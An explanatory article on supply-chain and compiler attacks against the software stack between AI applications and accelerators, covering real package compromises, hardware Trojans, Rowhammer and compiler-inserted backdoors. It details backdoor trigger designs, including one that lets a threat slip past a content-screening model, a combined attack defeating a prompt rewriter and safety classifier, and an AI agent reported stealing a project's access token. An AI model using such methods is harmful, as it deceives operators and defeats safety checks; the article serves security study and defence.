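# Compromised software between AI applications and hardware accelerators

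## What lies between an AI application and its accelerator

An accelerator is a chip built to do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar kind, and others include Google's TPUs and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones. An AI application rarely controls the chip directly. Instead, a stack of software from many suppliers turns the application's request into commands for the chip and returns the result. The term "intermediate software" covers the whole stack, from the library developers use to write a model down to the program that runs on the chip's own control processor.

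Each layer has to handle data or commands to do its job, so malicious code in a layer can read them and often change them. The answer can therefore be wrong even if the application, the model file and the chip are all unmodified.

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on systems that combine several AI models, divides such systems into an application layer, a software layer and a hardware layer. Its software layer includes everything from tools for chaining language models to the libraries that interface with the chip. This division is too coarse to show who can tamper with what, because a library runs with the rights of whoever started the program, while much of a driver runs inside the operating system. Following a single inference from the application down to the accelerator shows the finer divisions.

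### One image, from the call to the chip and back

Suppose a car's camera takes a picture of a stop sign, and a classifier has to identify it as one of 43 kinds of sign. The application first calls the framework (such as PyTorch), the library developers use to write and call models. The framework scales the picture and turns it into a tensor, an array of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels and three colours, the tensor has 150,528 numbers and takes up about 0.6 megabytes at four bytes each. It is stored in the application's ordinary memory.

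The compiler, which turns a model into optimised code for a particular chip, probably ran before the car left the factory. It merged operations that could run as one, picked fast code for each and perhaps lowered the numerical precision. It handled all the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but it does not process images from the road. Some systems compile when the application starts, and then the compiler may share the application's process. TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler and runtime, stores its result in a file called an engine. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, an engine contains the model's graph, compiled GPU code and pointers to plugins, and loading it sets all of this up inside the application's process with no sandbox. NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* equates loading an engine from an untrusted source with running untrusted native code on the GPU and the host.

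The application now passes its tensor to the runtime, the program that loads a model and schedules its operations on the accelerator. ONNX Runtime, an open-source example, holds the model as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges are tensors. It divides this graph among the machine's chips by checking which nodes each of its execution providers can run. An execution provider is an extension that supports a particular family of hardware. The application sets the order of preference, such as NVIDIA's GPU first and the ordinary processor for whatever remains. In the sample program in ONNX Runtime's documentation, the application opens the model with a list of providers, passes in an image and gets back an array, and nothing in those lines shows which library ran which operation.

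An extension is third-party code that a runtime loads to add an optimisation, an operation or support for a chip. One kind, the execution provider, has a good deal of control. According to ONNX Runtime's *Developing a Plugin Execution Provider Library*, a provider that compiles its part of the graph receives that part and returns the function that computes it. It can also supply the allocator that reserves memory, copy data between the processor and the device, and run its own code at the start and end of every inference. One outside library may therefore place the picture in memory, copy it to the GPU, run the network on it and copy the answer back.

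A provider typically runs the heavy operations by calling vendor libraries such as cuDNN, NVIDIA's collection of ready-made neural-network routines. Each call specifies an input, a set of weights and where to put the result. The result of one operation becomes the input of the next and normally stays in GPU memory. These libraries therefore handle the network's intermediate results, which the application never receives.

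The driver, below them, is the operating-system component that gives programs access to the accelerator and its memory. It controls the tables that determine which program can reach which parts of GPU memory, and it sets up the queues that carry commands to the chip. The driver handles buffers and commands rather than named tensors, so no label identifies a particular 602,112 bytes as a picture of a stop sign. An attacker at this level has wide access but must work out what the bytes mean, which is probably not very hard when the same sizes recur in the same order for every frame.

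Recent NVIDIA GPUs contain a small control processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, it takes over initialisation and management tasks that the driver used to perform on the main processor. NVIDIA distributes the GSP's firmware with the driver, and on Linux the files sit on the host's disk. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's description of a driver split between a host portion and a GPU portion. Outsiders can inspect the host portion much more easily, because NVIDIA distributes the firmware as binary files but has moved to open-source kernel modules on Linux since release R560, with some exceptions, as Tom's Hardware reported.

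The chip does the arithmetic, and the last operation leaves 43 logits, the scores the model gives its possible answers, in GPU memory. The runtime, or its provider, copies them back to the application's memory. The application then usually converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is the logit of answer i. If there were only three signs, with logits of 6 for "stop", 2 for "right of way" and 1 for "yield", the formula would give "stop" a probability of about 98 percent.

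### Who can reach what

| Layer | What it can read or change | Privileges |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Inputs, outputs and, where it runs the model, weights | The application's own |
| Compiler | The model's structure and weights, and the code it produces | Those of the build system or the application |
| Runtime | Inputs, weights, outputs and the order of operations | The application's own |
| Extension | Whatever tensors its interface delivers; as native code, potentially the rest of the process | The application's own |
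| Vendor libraries | Inputs, weights and results of each operation | The application's own |
| Driver | Commands, memory mappings and raw buffers | Operating-system kernel, with a part in the application's process |
| Firmware | The chip's state and management commands; access to tensors depends on the chip | The chip's control processor, outside the host's operating system |

The framework, the runtime, its extensions and the vendor libraries usually share one process. Operating systems protect processes from one another but not the components within a process, so an extension may be able to reach more data than its interface gives it. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents a malicious extension of this kind and compares what several systems give to outside code. ONNX Runtime's training mode gives the most, passing a registered extension both gradients and weights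 between training steps. PyTorch offers hooks, functions that a developer attaches at particular points in a model. A TensorRT plugin receives only the input tensors it declares.

Those limits apply to what the interface delivers, but native code in the same process could in principle also search the rest of that process's memory. Rahaman and colleagues restrict their own extension to operations that the interface supports to avoid detection, because host monitoring is designed to catch actions such as opening a network connection or starting another program.

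Such an attacker does not fit neatly into the usual privilege levels. The survey by Banerjee and colleagues has four: remote software access, privileged software access (control of the operating system, hypervisor or firmware), digital hardware access and physical access. A compromised driver belongs at the privileged level. A malicious extension has no administrator rights, yet it may have access to the picture, the weights and the answer, which are most of what someone attacking the model would use those rights to reach.

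### Why the layers admit outside code

Hardware is too varied for any one group of developers to support alone. ONNX Runtime's providers cover chips from NVIDIA, Intel, AMD, Qualcomm, Apple, Huawei and Rockchip, among others, with several providers still in preview. ONNX Runtime's developers increasingly keep provider code outside the project. The commit *Update docs for adding an execution provider* makes plugins the recommended way to add a chip and deprecates the older way of putting the provider in the runtime's own source code. An application can register a plugin by giving the path to the plugin's library file, as *Using a Plugin Execution Provider Library* shows.

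PyTorch's *Autoload Mechanism* (2025) describes how a program that imports PyTorch now automatically loads any installed outside backend that has registered itself, even if the program never mentions that backend. PyTorch's tutorial uses Intel's Gaudi and Huawei's Ascend accelerators as examples. The motive is sensible, since existing applications can then run on new chips without modification. But an auditor can no longer identify all the code that will handle an application's tensors by reading the application's source code.

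Speed is the other reason extensions share the application's memory. A runtime could put each extension in a separate process and copy tensors across the boundary, and for one small picture the delay would be slight. But the intermediate tensors are larger. The first layer of a common image network turns a picture of this size into 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers, about 3.2 megabytes, and dozens of layers follow. Developers therefore favour zero-copy execution, in which the extension works directly on the memory where the tensor already lies. Rahaman and colleagues argue that copying through an isolation boundary would defeat the purpose of an accelerator, though an operator who cared enough about isolation could accept the slowdown. Sharing only the necessary memory between separate processes would be faster than copying and would protect the rest of the application, but not the shared tensor,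 which the extension must be able to read and often to write.

The volume of code makes review unrealistic. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) measures 48 open-source projects that together could make up a working AI system. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and indirect dependencies bring the total to 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Only part of this code is used during inference, because the count includes software for data collection and training, but even a small fraction would be far more than anyone reads before installing it.

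### What an attacker can violate

Security engineers classify harm by the property it violates. *Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) defines three such properties for AI systems. Integrity means that no attacker alters a component or the connections between components. Confidentiality means that the system does not leak secrets, such as training data or the weights of a proprietary model. Availability means that no attacker interferes with execution, such as by crashing or delaying a component. In the car, a stop sign classified as "right of way" is a failure of integrity, leaked camera footage is a failure of confidentiality, and a label that arrives after the junction is a failure of availability. *Cascade* also classifies replacing a model with an inferior one as a failure of availability. That seems wrong, because the application still gets an answer on time, but the answer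 is worse.

Any claim that one of these properties holds depends on a trusted computing base, which is every component that must behave correctly for the claim to be true. The claim "the model file on this disk is unaltered" has a fairly small base, consisting of the tool that computes the file's checksum and the system it runs on. The claim "this label is what the approved model gives for this picture" depends on every layer in the table and the chip. "Trusted" here means only that the claim depends on the component, whether or not anyone has examined it. Rahaman and colleagues observe that runtime extensions are part of this base by default. Attestation, a signed report from hardware stating which software the machine loaded, can identify components in the base but does not establish that they behave correctly.

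A backdoor is an integrity failure that is hard to detect because it appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger, such as a small sticker on a stop sign. Ordinary test pictures don't contain the sticker, so the system's measured accuracy stays normal. Much of the research concerns backdoors that attackers train into a model's weights, but *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work that inserted them during compilation or in the software that executes the model.

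### Input, execution and output

Inference can be written as y = f(x, w), where x is the input tensor, w the weights, f the sequence of operations and y the logits. An attacker in the intermediate software can tamper with x before it reaches the model, with f or w while the model runs, or with y before the application reads it.

If the application logs the camera frame before an attacker tampers with it, the log is misleading because it shows a stop sign while the model received something else. An investigator who runs the logged frame on a clean machine gets the right answer, which shows that something went wrong after logging but not where. An attacker in this position can also add the trigger for a backdoor already in the model without going near the physical sign.

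Malicious code can tamper with the execution by overwriting a few weights in GPU memory after the runtime has loaded them, skipping an operation, or substituting a different routine for the one the compiler chose. The model file on disk does not change, so its checksum still matches. An attacker can also slow the computation down without changing its results, which may be enough to cause harm in a car.

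The output is the smallest target. Here it consists of 43 numbers, and an attacker can change them without understanding the network that produced them. In the three-sign example, adding 5 to the logit for "right of way" raises it from 2 to 7. The probability of "stop" falls from 98 percent to about 27 percent, and "right of way" becomes the top prediction at 73 percent. The attacker does need a rule for when to act, because operators would soon withdraw a system that misread every stop sign. Code that can also read the input, or the activations inside the network, can supply such a rule.

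Inputs and outputs are harder to separate in language models. The model produces one set of logits for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the token that the software picks becomes part of the input for the next step. Altering a single output therefore alters the input for every later step.

Not every layer lets an attacker tamper at all three points. An execution provider does if it runs the whole network. With a compiler that runs only at the factory, the attacker has to build the interference into the program in advance. A driver can change any of these tensors in memory if the attacker can identify the right bytes.

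### Four neighbouring threats

Several other attacks end in the same wrong label, and compromised intermediate software is easy to confuse with them.

An adversarial input is one altered to make an intact model, running on intact software, give a wrong output. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) mentions an attack of this kind that succeeded on all ten Android apps that the attack's developers chose as representative.

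A victim who downloads a poisoned model file gets either a backdoor in the weights or code that runs when the file is loaded. Cesarano and Monperrus note that in February 2024 researchers found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, that could run arbitrary code on any machine that loaded them. Poisoned model files are hard to separate from compromised intermediate software, because code in a model file can alter the runtime, and a TensorRT engine is both a model file and a program.

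A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit in a chip. Warnecke and colleagues put one into the design of a commercial accelerator from Xilinx. The accelerator cannot hold a whole model, so software streams the weights to it in portions. The Trojan compares the incoming data with a stored list and replaces 30 weights, 0.069 percent of the total, just before the computation. When a trigger covering 6.25 percent of the image is present, the chip classifies a stop sign as "right of way". The model in the software never changes, so inspecting it reveals nothing. The attack is difficult because the attacker must corrupt the chip's design or manufacture, later obtain the model from a deployed device, and then load the altered weights into the Trojan.

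*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that splits a backdoor between the model and the hardware, so that neither contains all of it. Slight changes to the model make a few neurons produce unusually high values when the trigger appears. A circuit that monitors those neurons then activates a second circuit, which changes the logits. Across four image benchmarks, nearly all triggered inputs received the attacker's chosen answer.

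Rowhammer is a fault in memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to one row of cells makes charge leak from neighbouring rows until bits flip. An attacker does not need to put malicious code in the victim's software, only to run an ordinary program on the same GPU. Earlier work used such flips to corrupt a model's weights and degrade its accuracy, and NVIDIA advised switching on error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets around this protection. With error correction off, the attack produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. With it on, silent corruption was rare. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that a day of hammering one bank of memory produced one silent error and 11 that the GPU detected but could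 not correct. Errors this rare are poorly suited to controlling a classifier's output, but they were enough for the researchers to gain administrator rights on the host, which would allow an attacker to replace the driver.

Attackers can also combine these methods. In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues used a code-injection flaw in ordinary software to bypass the component that rewrites a user's prompt, then used Rowhammer to defeat the separate model that screens for unsafe requests. As a result, a prompt that either safeguard might have stopped reached the main language model unaltered.

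## How malicious code reaches these layers

An attacker can get malicious code into one of these layers by passing off a fake package as genuine, getting a hostile change accepted into a trusted project, taking over a project's release process, or exploiting a flaw in software the victim already runs. All four methods work remotely, and the attacker often doesn't know in advance who the victims will be. Cesarano and Monperrus counted more than 11,000 packages behind a working AI system, so attackers have many possible entry points.

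### A fake package in place of the genuine one

Python developers usually install libraries with pip, a program that downloads them from a public registry called the Python Package Index (PyPI). Anyone can upload a package to PyPI under any unused name. Some projects also keep packages on their own servers and tell users to have pip search both places. If a package exists only on the project's server, an attacker can register the same name on PyPI without breaking into anything. Pip may then fetch the attacker's copy even though the user typed the correct command. Security engineers call this dependency confusion.

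In December 2022, a fake package reached users of PyTorch's nightly builds, which are experimental versions published every day. The builds depended on torchtriton, a package containing Triton, a compiler that produces GPU code. PyTorch hosted torchtriton on its own index, but someone uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the public Python package index, which took precedence. According to PyTorch's incident report, anyone who used pip to install the Linux nightly build between 25 and 30 December received the fake, but users of the stable release did not.

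The fake package carried a compiled program that ran when other code imported Triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program collected the machine's name, the user's name, environment variables (where developers often keep passwords), the keys for logging in to other computers and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory. It sent them out disguised as DNS queries, the address lookups that most networks let through. PyTorch's report gives no count of affected machines. The uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data, according to Wiz's *PyTorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022), but a harmless demonstration would not have needed private keys.

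PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI so that nobody could use that name for the same attack again. Other projects that split their packages between two indexes have to protect their own names. Of the cases here, torchtriton came closest to the accelerator, because the fake package was installed in place of the Triton compiler. It could have tampered with the GPU code that Triton produces, but PyTorch's list of what the program did includes no such tampering.

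### A hostile change in a trusted project

Open-source projects accept code from strangers, so an attacker can submit useful work until the maintainers trust them and then add something harmful. The best-known case was outside AI. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered that two releases of XZ Utils, a compression package found on most Linux systems, contained code that could let an attacker into servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for about two years and had become a maintainer. Part of the malicious code was in binary files that looked like test data, where someone reading the source code would not have seen it.

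Precompiled binaries make it easier for malicious code to reach these layers. Suppose a contributor offers code that lets a runtime support a new chip, and part of it is a compiled library. The maintainers can check that the library is fast and gives the right answers on ordinary inputs, but they can't read it like source code. A backdoor in it would pass their tests. Chip manufacturers supply only binaries for much of this stack. A plugin that an application loads from a file may never go through the runtime project's review.

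A hostile change can also do damage before anyone accepts it. GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, can run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a change. If a project misconfigures such a job, a stranger's proposal can expose the project's credentials. According to SOCRadar, a security company, an autonomous AI agent called hackerbot-claw exploited such a mistake in late February 2026 to obtain a privileged access token from the Trivy project, which makes a scanner that checks software for known security flaws.

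Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, replaced the exposed credentials, but not all at once. SOCRadar reports that the criminal group TeamPCP used the remaining access to take over Trivy's releases. The next victim was a project that used Trivy to check its own code.

### A genuine project with a hijacked release

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to language models from many providers. It handles the prompts and answers when a model runs on a provider's accelerators, though it is not part of the stack between an application and an accelerator in the same machine. Users get it from the same registries as frameworks and runtimes. Attackers hijacked its releases twice in 2026.

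The first attack began on 19 March, when the attackers redirected version labels in one of the repositories for Trivy, a security scanner, to a malicious release (Snyk, *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*). LiteLLM's build process always installed the newest Trivy without checking it against a known checksum, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. As a result, LiteLLM's build system ran the attackers' code. The official Python advisory, reproduced in Openwall (2026), says that this exposed an API token and that the malicious LiteLLM releases followed.

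On 24 March at 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release workflow. They uploaded version 1.82.8 13 minutes later. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when an application imported LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran in every Python program in the environment where it was installed, even programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

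Both versions searched for passwords, cloud credentials and login keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The startup file also had a bug. It launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the machine ran out of memory. One user whose computer froze traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on longer.

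Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes. Snyk gives a quarantine time of about 13:38 UTC, which would mean they were available for three hours. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) repeats the 40-minute figure and adds that PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00. LiteLLM's advice covers the longer period: anyone who installed the package before 16:00 without specifying a version should check whether they were affected. Users of LiteLLM's official container image (a bundle of a program and everything it needs) were not affected, because the image specified an exact version of each dependency.

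Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. A domain's presence in the archive does not by itself show that the attackers entered that company's systems.

LiteLLM then rebuilt its release process. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, releases now went through a private repository, the project signed its container images, and only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish. On 21 October, attackers got a malicious version, 1.107.0, through the new process.

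*Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026), which draws on LiteLLM's investigation, traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system that ran AI agents. The team noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled this one. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the system and found a GitHub token that the agents used to propose code changes. The token belonged to an owner of the organisation and had no limits on its permissions. Within hours the attacker had used it to steal tokens from two engineers with maintainer rights to the project.

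On the morning of 21 October the attacker switched off the protection on the release code and pointed the pipeline at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI" instead of "BerriAI". Publishing still required approval. Earlier that week, however, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule about the office laptop so that it could release fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start it and another to approve it, and afterwards deleted the records of the run. (Help Net Security's early report describes a different origin, tokens that leaked through log files. This was LiteLLM's theory on the first day, and the company has since replaced it.)

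The package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the infected container images were available for just over two and a half hours. The security firm Wiz estimated about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). Automated build systems make many of the downloads of any popular package, so the number of people affected is probably lower, although one infected build can end up on many machines.

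The malware again used Python's startup files. This time it also looked for the login files of AI coding assistants and the database where LiteLLM stores its users' keys to model providers. It could also load tools for running more code on the machine. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to, presumably to run models at the victims' expense.

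Checking that the package came from the project's own pipeline would have exposed the March releases. It would have missed the malicious October release, version 1.107.0, because the project's pipeline "built, signed and published" it (LiteLLM, 2026). Reading the official source code would not have helped either, because the malware was never in it. A user would have had to compare the package with the source, which is practical only if the project's builds are reproducible.

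### A flaw that lets an outsider run code

Sometimes the software is exactly what its developers meant to publish, but a mistake in it lets outside data run as code. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading and running models, had such a flaw (CVE-2026-4372).

An attacker can exploit CVE-2026-4372, a vulnerability in the Transformers library, by publishing a model on Hugging Face. An internal setting in the model's configuration file selects the code for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. The attacker points this setting to their own repository. When a victim loads the model with the standard command, Transformers downloads the code from that repository and runs it with all of the victim's privileges on the machine, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026).

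The official record, MITRE's *Arbitrary Remote Code Execution via `_attn_implementation_internal` Config Injection in huggingface/transformers* (2026), appeared on 24 May and lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the user has installed the optional kernels package. The narrower range seems more plausible, because Transformers needs that package to fetch ready-made GPU routines from Hugging Face's site.

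Transformers has a setting, trust_remote_code, that is supposed to block code that comes with a model. SC Media reports that the attack worked even with the setting at "False", the value Hugging Face recommends. The same safeguard failed in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image and video generation. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes three flaws that researchers at Zafran Labs found. Diffusers downloaded a model in two steps and applied the check only to the first. Through one of the flaws, an attacker who changed the repository between the steps could get unchecked code onto the machine. Version 0.38.0, released in early May, fixed all three.

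A milder fault turned up in Transformers in September. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that some versions saved a model's code to disk before asking the user for permission, though they did not run it without consent. The repeated failures of this safeguard suggest that it is difficult to block a model's code in libraries that have so many ways of loading code.

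These accounts describe what an attacker could do and do not report any victims. The Transformers flaw could allow tampering as well as theft, because the attacker's code replaces a routine that handles the model's intermediate results. In principle, an attacker could supply an attention routine with a backdoor. Drivers also have exploitable flaws, which could give an attacker higher privileges.

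### What the attackers did with their access

The fake torchtriton package and all three malicious LiteLLM releases stole credentials and other private data. There is no publicly confirmed case of compromised intermediate software altering an AI model's computations in the field, but Rahaman and colleagues have altered computations inside ONNX Runtime with a research prototype.

The attackers had enough access to try tampering with the framework, because code in a Python startup file runs inside every Python process in the environment. On a server that runs its own models, this includes the process that holds the inputs, weights and answers. There, the code could replace framework functions before the application calls them.

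Attackers probably steal cloud credentials rather than change a model's answers because stolen credentials are useful whoever they belong to, whereas changing answers pays only if the attacker knows what the victim uses the model for. Attackers have used hijacked releases to change results when they could make money from any victim. In September 2025, in an attack that didn't involve an AI model, someone tricked a developer into revealing his login and added malicious code to at least 18 popular JavaScript packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. According to Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025), the code redirected cryptocurrency payments to the attackers' accounts while the screen could still look correct.

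Tampering with a model would also be harder to notice. The March malware crashed machines, and an outside researcher reported the October release within half an hour. Slightly altered logits would not cause a crash, and the tampering need not send anything over the network. A silent change can last for days. For six days in July 2026, an ordinary bug in two versions of the LiteLLM gateway rearranged certain requests in a way that stopped a provider from reusing earlier work. Some customers' daily costs doubled or tripled, but the answers remained correct, and the only symptoms were higher bills and less reuse.

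The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence about mass attacks like the two on LiteLLM, because many people examined that malware afterwards. It is much weaker evidence about an attack on a single operator, because the altered extension might never reach a public registry.

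## Backdoors added during compilation

A car that uses an AI model runs a compiled version of it, while an auditor may examine only the model before compilation. If the auditor checks the training data, tests the model's answers, scans its weights and finds no backdoor, the operator can conclude that the program in the car is safe only by assuming that compilation preserves the model's behaviour.

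A tampered compiler can add a backdoor to a model. Even an unmodified compiler can add one if whoever supplied the model knew how that compiler would change the rounding of the model's sums.

### Thompson's argument

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in "Reflections on Trusting Trust" (1984) how a compiler can add a backdoor to programs whose source code is clean. In his example, an attacker changes a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the compiled version. The login program's source stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source can find the change. The attacker therefore makes the compiler also recognise its own source code, and add both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the compiler's original source. Both programs now have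 clean source code, but every new copy of the compiler that users build with the infected one is infected too. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code can protect people from code they did not write entirely themselves.

For a neural network, the architecture and weights take the place of the source code, and they are what auditors usually inspect.

### A compiler that adds a backdoor

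Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues applied the argument to neural networks in *ImpNet* (2022). They modified TVM, an open-source compiler for neural networks, so that it adds a detector and a switch to the model's computation graph. The detector searches the input for a trigger, and the switch replaces the model's answer when the detector finds one. If d is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the compiled program in effect returns (1 − d)·f(x) + d·y*, where f(x) is the model's own answer and y* is the attacker's. The switch uses only basic arithmetic, so it looks like the other operations in a neural network.

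The trigger is a pattern of repetition in the input. The attacker chooses a string of ones and zeros, called the mask. The trigger is present if the input contains a stretch as long as the mask in which a single value, whatever it is, appears at every position marked 1 and at no position marked 0.

With the mask 10110, the input 7, 3, 9, 3, 3, 5, 2 contains the trigger because the stretch 3, 9, 3, 3, 5 has a 3 wherever the mask has a 1 and nowhere else. The input 8, 4, 1, 4, 4, 6 also contains it, with 4 as the repeated value. If the 9 in the first input were a 3, the stretch would read 3, 3, 3, 3, 5, and the program would give its normal answer.

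In an image, the mask covers a 10-by-10-pixel patch in three colours. This gives 300 positions that each either match or don't, so the trigger has 300 bits of entropy, or about 2 × 10^90 possible masks. The attacker picks an area with little contrast and shifts the colour values by a single step, which people can't see. Clifford and colleagues hid a trigger in the front paw of a cat in an image.

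In text, the repeated value can be the word "and", with the mask setting the distances between successive "and"s. Clifford and colleagues tried this on a language model that screens text for harmful content. The model flagged a threat to blow up buses and train stations, but not a similar threat whose "and"s were spaced to match the mask. An attacker who doesn't want to reword a text can insert blank braille characters, which look like spaces in many typefaces. The software that splits the text into tokens treats the words they touch as unknown, and the spacing of these unknown words matches the same mask.

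With seven "and"s at most nine tokens apart, there are 9^7, or about 4.8 million, possible spacings, which is just over 22 bits. The chosen pattern did not occur in a copy of Wikipedia. However, a defender who knew the scheme and tested a thousand texts a second could try every spacing in about 80 minutes, and Clifford and colleagues claim only that the scheme would defeat a casual defender. The 300-bit image trigger has too many possible values to search this way.

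The backdoor worked on 100 percent of triggered inputs and did not reduce accuracy on clean ones. The compiler wrote this backdoor into the program as a rule, so these figures are less impressive than they would be for a backdoor trained into the weights, which is statistical and may misfire.

An audit of the training data or the weights can't find the backdoor because the attacker changes neither. Retraining the model doesn't help if the operator then compiles it with the same compiler. Black-box testing, in which the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, finds the backdoor only if the auditor happens to include the trigger in an input.

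Clifford and colleagues examined the compiled program of an infected language model with Ghidra, a tool that reconstructs readable code from machine code. The program's top-level structure was unchanged. The backdoor added about 600 lines to one function of 12,000 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. The names of the three added functions gave a hint of what they did, but an attacker who distributes a finished binary can remove the names, and 114 functions in this binary already had no names. Clifford and colleagues judge that an inspector who already knew about the attack could find the backdoor, but that inspectors could not find it in general.

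An attacker could deliver such a compiler as a binary, distribute models already compiled with it, or hide the code in a contribution that adds support for a new chip. Even if the contribution is readable source code, Clifford and colleagues think that only a line-by-line reading would catch it, because automated tools look for programming errors, which this code doesn't contain.

### Three meanings of "the same model"

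ImpNet requires control of the compiler. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, asked whether an official compiler that nobody has modified could turn a harmless-looking model into a backdoored one. To answer, they had to say what it means for compilation to preserve behaviour. They write M for the original model and C for the compiled one, and define three kinds of equivalence:

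- **Semantic equivalence:** M(x) = C(x) for every possible input x. The two produce exactly the same scores.
- **Decision equivalence:** argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for every possible input. The scores may differ, but the highest one always belongs to the same answer.
- **Observable decision equivalence:** the highest-scoring answer is the same for every input in a finite sample.

An auditor wants at least decision equivalence, but can only observe agreement on a sample. Chen and colleagues ran three models on 100 random test images before and after compiling them with PyTorch's compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime, on both a CPU and a GPU. In every case some scores changed, by at most about a millionth, but no labels did. Even when the labels agree on 100 random inputs, they could still differ on as many as 3 percent of inputs of the same kind, and the test gives no assurance about inputs chosen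 by an attacker.

### Why the scores differ

Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000 the available numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

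Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result can depend on how the terms are grouped, although swapping the two numbers in a single addition does not change the result.

The differences inside a neural network are usually much smaller. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) takes a table of 10,000 entries, each equal to 0.01, and adds up their squares. The exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 gave 0.99999994 and an H100 gave 0.99999905. The results differ because the software selects different multiplication routines for the two chips, and these group the terms differently.

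Compilers regroup sums to compute them faster. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps. A chip that adds pairs in parallel, then pairs of their totals, and so on, needs only ten rounds. Compilers also merge operations. In an example from Chen and colleagues, TVM replaces the original model's ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are algebraically equal, but their floating-point results can differ in the last digit because 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have no exact binary form and the two versions round at different points.

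The compiler works as its developers intended, and for nearly every input the difference is far too small to matter.

### How a rounding difference becomes a backdoor

In this scenario, the attacker publishes a model and never touches the victim's compiler. The trigger should have no effect before compilation but activate the backdoor afterwards. To create this change in behavior, the attacker can use only a numerical discrepancy of perhaps a millionth between the original and compiled models.

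Chen and colleagues give that discrepancy a large effect by splitting the network at its first activation layer. A common kind of activation function turns negative numbers into zero and lets positive ones through, so a tiny difference that moves a number across zero determines whether the signal continues.

The attack has three steps. First, the attacker optimises a small patch, the trigger, until it produces higher values in the first part of the network than clean pictures do. Suppose that one channel never exceeds 4 on clean pictures, and that with the trigger it reaches 5.000000 in the original model and 5.000001 in the compiled one. Second, the attacker adjusts the layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to its result, so that it subtracts 5.0000005. The channel is now positive only when the compiled model processes a triggered picture. Otherwise, the activation function sets it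 to zero. Third, the attacker retrains the rest of the network to give the chosen label when the channel is positive and the correct label when it is zero. Training needs gradients, which a compiled program generally can't supply, so the attacker uses the original model's gradients as an approximation.

In practice, the values vary from picture to picture, and no threshold separates them perfectly. The attack first searches for a threshold that works for 95 percent of cases in at least one channel, and lowers that percentage if there is none.

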